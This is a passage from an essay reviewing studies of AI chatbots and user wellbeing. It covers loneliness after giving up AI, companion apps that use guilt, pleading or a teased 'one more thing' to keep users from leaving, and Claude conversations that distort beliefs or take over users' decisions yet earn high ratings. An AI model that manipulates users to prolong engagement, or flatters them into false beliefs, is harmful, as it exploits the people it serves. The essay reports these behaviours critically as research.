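Experiments that ask people to stop using AI provide better evidence about causes. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, and blocked more than thirty assistants to enforce this. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group. That group also saw more people in person, felt better supported, and spent no less time working. Two weeks after the trial, when everyone could use AI again, the difference in loneliness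 was 0.16 standard deviations among the 442 people who responded.

These effects are small, and the participants knew which group they were in. They had also all been willing to give up AI for $40 a week, so people who felt they could not do without it probably did not take part. The trial found no clear change in mood or general well-being.

Surprisingly, about 84 per cent of these people said they used ChatGPT most often for productivity rather than company, and some of those who gave it up said they had asked friends or colleagues the questions they would otherwise have typed. Most rules for companion chatbots would not address this, because a chatbot can comply with them while answering work questions all day. This is also a problem for Anthropic's test of whether a user would endorse his reliance on reflection, because he may be glad never to learn to program and still not notice that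 he has stopped talking to the colleague who used to help him. It might do him some good if the chatbot sometimes suggested asking a colleague, though it would be unbearable if it refused to help until he had.

### What happens when users say goodbye

De Freitas and colleagues studied whether companion apps try to stop people leaving. They had GPT-4o play a human user in conversations with six popular apps. After four exchanges, the simulated user said something like "I think I'll log off now", and two of the researchers judged whether the app's reply was emotionally manipulative. The team ran 200 of these conversations for each app.

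Manipulative replies made up 59 per cent of the total for PolyBuzz, 57 for Talkie, 31 for Replika, 26.5 for Character.ai and 13.5 for Chai, an average of 37.4 per cent. The sixth app, Flourish, produced none. It is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, which has a stated social purpose as well as a duty to its shareholders. Flourish shows that a companion app can let people leave without manipulating them, though one app cannot prove that its purpose made the difference.

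In a separate experiment, 1,161 American adults chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. The researchers randomly varied the AI's reply to the goodbye and measured how long people stayed.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average extra time (seconds) | Average extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| Wishes the user a calm day | 16 | 0.2 |
| Says it exists only for the user and begs them not to go | 42 | 0.9 |
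| Complains that the user is leaving already | 43 | 1.0 |
| Protests that it never got an answer | 55 | 1.5 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 |
| Says there is one more thing it wants to tell them | 98 | 3.6 |

Curiosity explained the effect of the last reply, and anger explained some of the extra messages people sent after all the manipulative replies. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. Many were being polite, including one who offered to talk again later after the chatbot pretended to hold on to him. The manipulation may also hurt companies, since in a further experiment it made people more inclined to give up the app and speak badly of it.

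This is the strongest evidence for legal rules. Anyone who thinks companies will care for their users without compulsion has to explain why Replika, despite its slogan about caring, manipulated almost a third of the people who tried to leave it, or at least the simulated ones. The conduct is easy to define and to count, so a legislator could ban it and a regulator could check. (The researchers tested the apps in 2025 or earlier, and the companies may have changed them since.)

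But a ban on pleading with users would not cover the most effective tactic in the table, saying "I want to say one more thing." This is an ordinary remark between friends, and only 4 per cent of the people who replied to it reacted negatively. Legislators could hardly forbid the sentence, but a court applying a duty of loyalty could ask why the company had designed its chatbot to say it whenever someone tried to leave.

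### Conversations that users rate highly

Users do not always object to conversations that may harm them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. The researchers had Claude classify the conversations to protect users' privacy. They looked for cases where Claude might confirm a false belief, make a moral judgment in the user's place, or take over a personal decision.

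Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious risk of distorting someone's beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases. The risk was concentrated in personal matters. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of some kind, compared with less than 1 per cent of those on software. Some users had Claude write messages to a partner or someone they were attracted to, sent them, and came back full of regret, saying things such as "it wasn't me".

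Sharma and colleagues also examined how users rated such conversations, using a separate set of more than 500,000 interactions that people had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with at least a moderate risk received a larger share of thumbs up than average, as did those in which the user had visibly adopted a false belief. Ratings fell well below average only when users had acted against their own values or judgment, which they often said they regretted.

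A company that trains its chatbot to earn good ratings could therefore make it worse for people. The researchers also tested a system that Anthropic had trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless replies. Selecting the replies this system preferred did not much change how often a model took over in response to prompts designed to elicit that behaviour.

These findings are also a problem for care theorists. Noddings and Tronto both use the response of the person cared for to tell whether care has worked, but here people responded warmly to conversations that may have weakened their judgment. Care theorists can answer that a carer should keep paying attention after the first reaction. The woman who liked the message Claude wrote for her may hate it a few days later, after her boyfriend has read it, so a developer that wants to know whether it is caring well should ask her again then.

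The study has limits. Claude usually rated conversations much as human judges did, but it sometimes misclassified them. People who click thumbs up or thumbs down may differ from those who don't, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful reply. The researchers also examined each conversation separately, so they could not have detected that a man was gradually giving up his friends over five months.

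### The comparison nobody seems to have made

None of these researchers compared a chatbot designed to meet a standard of care with one designed only to follow rules, and there may be no such trial yet. *PsychEthicsBench* (2026) tested 14 models against 392 principles from Australian mental health ethics and found that they often handled sensitive questions poorly. Models specialised for mental health sometimes did worse than the general models they were built from. The study shows that written principles can be turned into a detailed test, but not that patients do better with a model that passes it. *How Do Language Models Process Ethical Instructions?* (2026) came closer to the missing trial by comparing forms of ethical instruction on four models, but it did not compare instructions based on care with instructions based on law.

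None of these studies tested the notices that American companion laws require. *The Rise of AI Companions* recommends making it explicit that a chatbot is not a person, but there may be no published trial of these notices. The indirect evidence is discouraging. Kirk and colleagues' participants knew they were talking to an AI system and became attached to it anyway. The people who said a polite goodbye to De Freitas's chatbot also knew what it was. A reminder might still help someone who has lost track of the time or begun to believe that the chatbot loves him.

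A useful trial would recruit adults who already talk to a companion chatbot several times a week, since they are the people these standards are meant to protect. Researchers would randomly assign them to four groups for a year:

- an ordinary warm companion that meets the current legal requirements for adults
- the same companion with further fixed rules, such as never claiming to have feelings and never delaying a goodbye
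- a companion trained to notice what each user needs, give competent help and change its approach when the help is not working
- no companion, but a daily word game

Every chatbot would direct suicidal users to crisis services, because no ethics committee should approve a trial that left this out. In each chatbot group, half the users would see a notice every thirty minutes that they were talking to an AI, and the other half would see it only at the start. The researchers would have to run part of the trial somewhere that does not require the first notice to find out whether it has an effect.

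The trial would have to be large. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of *d* standard deviations at the usual 5 per cent level of significance, each group needs about this many people:

*n* = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

Detecting a difference of 0.10, the size Zhao and colleagues found, would require nearly 1,600 people in each group to stay to the end. Measuring everyone's loneliness beforehand would reduce that number considerably, but people drop out of long studies, so researchers would need to recruit many more than they expected to keep.

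Loneliness and time spent with other people should be the main measures, and users' ratings should not decide the result. At the start, each person would say what they wanted from the chatbot and which friends they would be sorry to lose touch with. Researchers would ask about those friends every three months, and again a month after the chatbot was taken away. They would also send each version messages like the widower's about his ankles and have doctors grade the answers.

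If the third group ended the year less lonely than the second, with no more medical mistakes, that would be good evidence for training chatbots to care instead of only adding rules. If its members became more attached and gained nothing, as happened with Kirk's relationship-seeking chatbots, fixed rules would look safer. Either way, the trial would test a design only while independent researchers controlled it. A company could adopt the winning version and alter it six months later when subscriptions fell. A regulator could check for such changes by repeating De Freitas's test every few months, since saying goodbye to an app 200 times costs very little.
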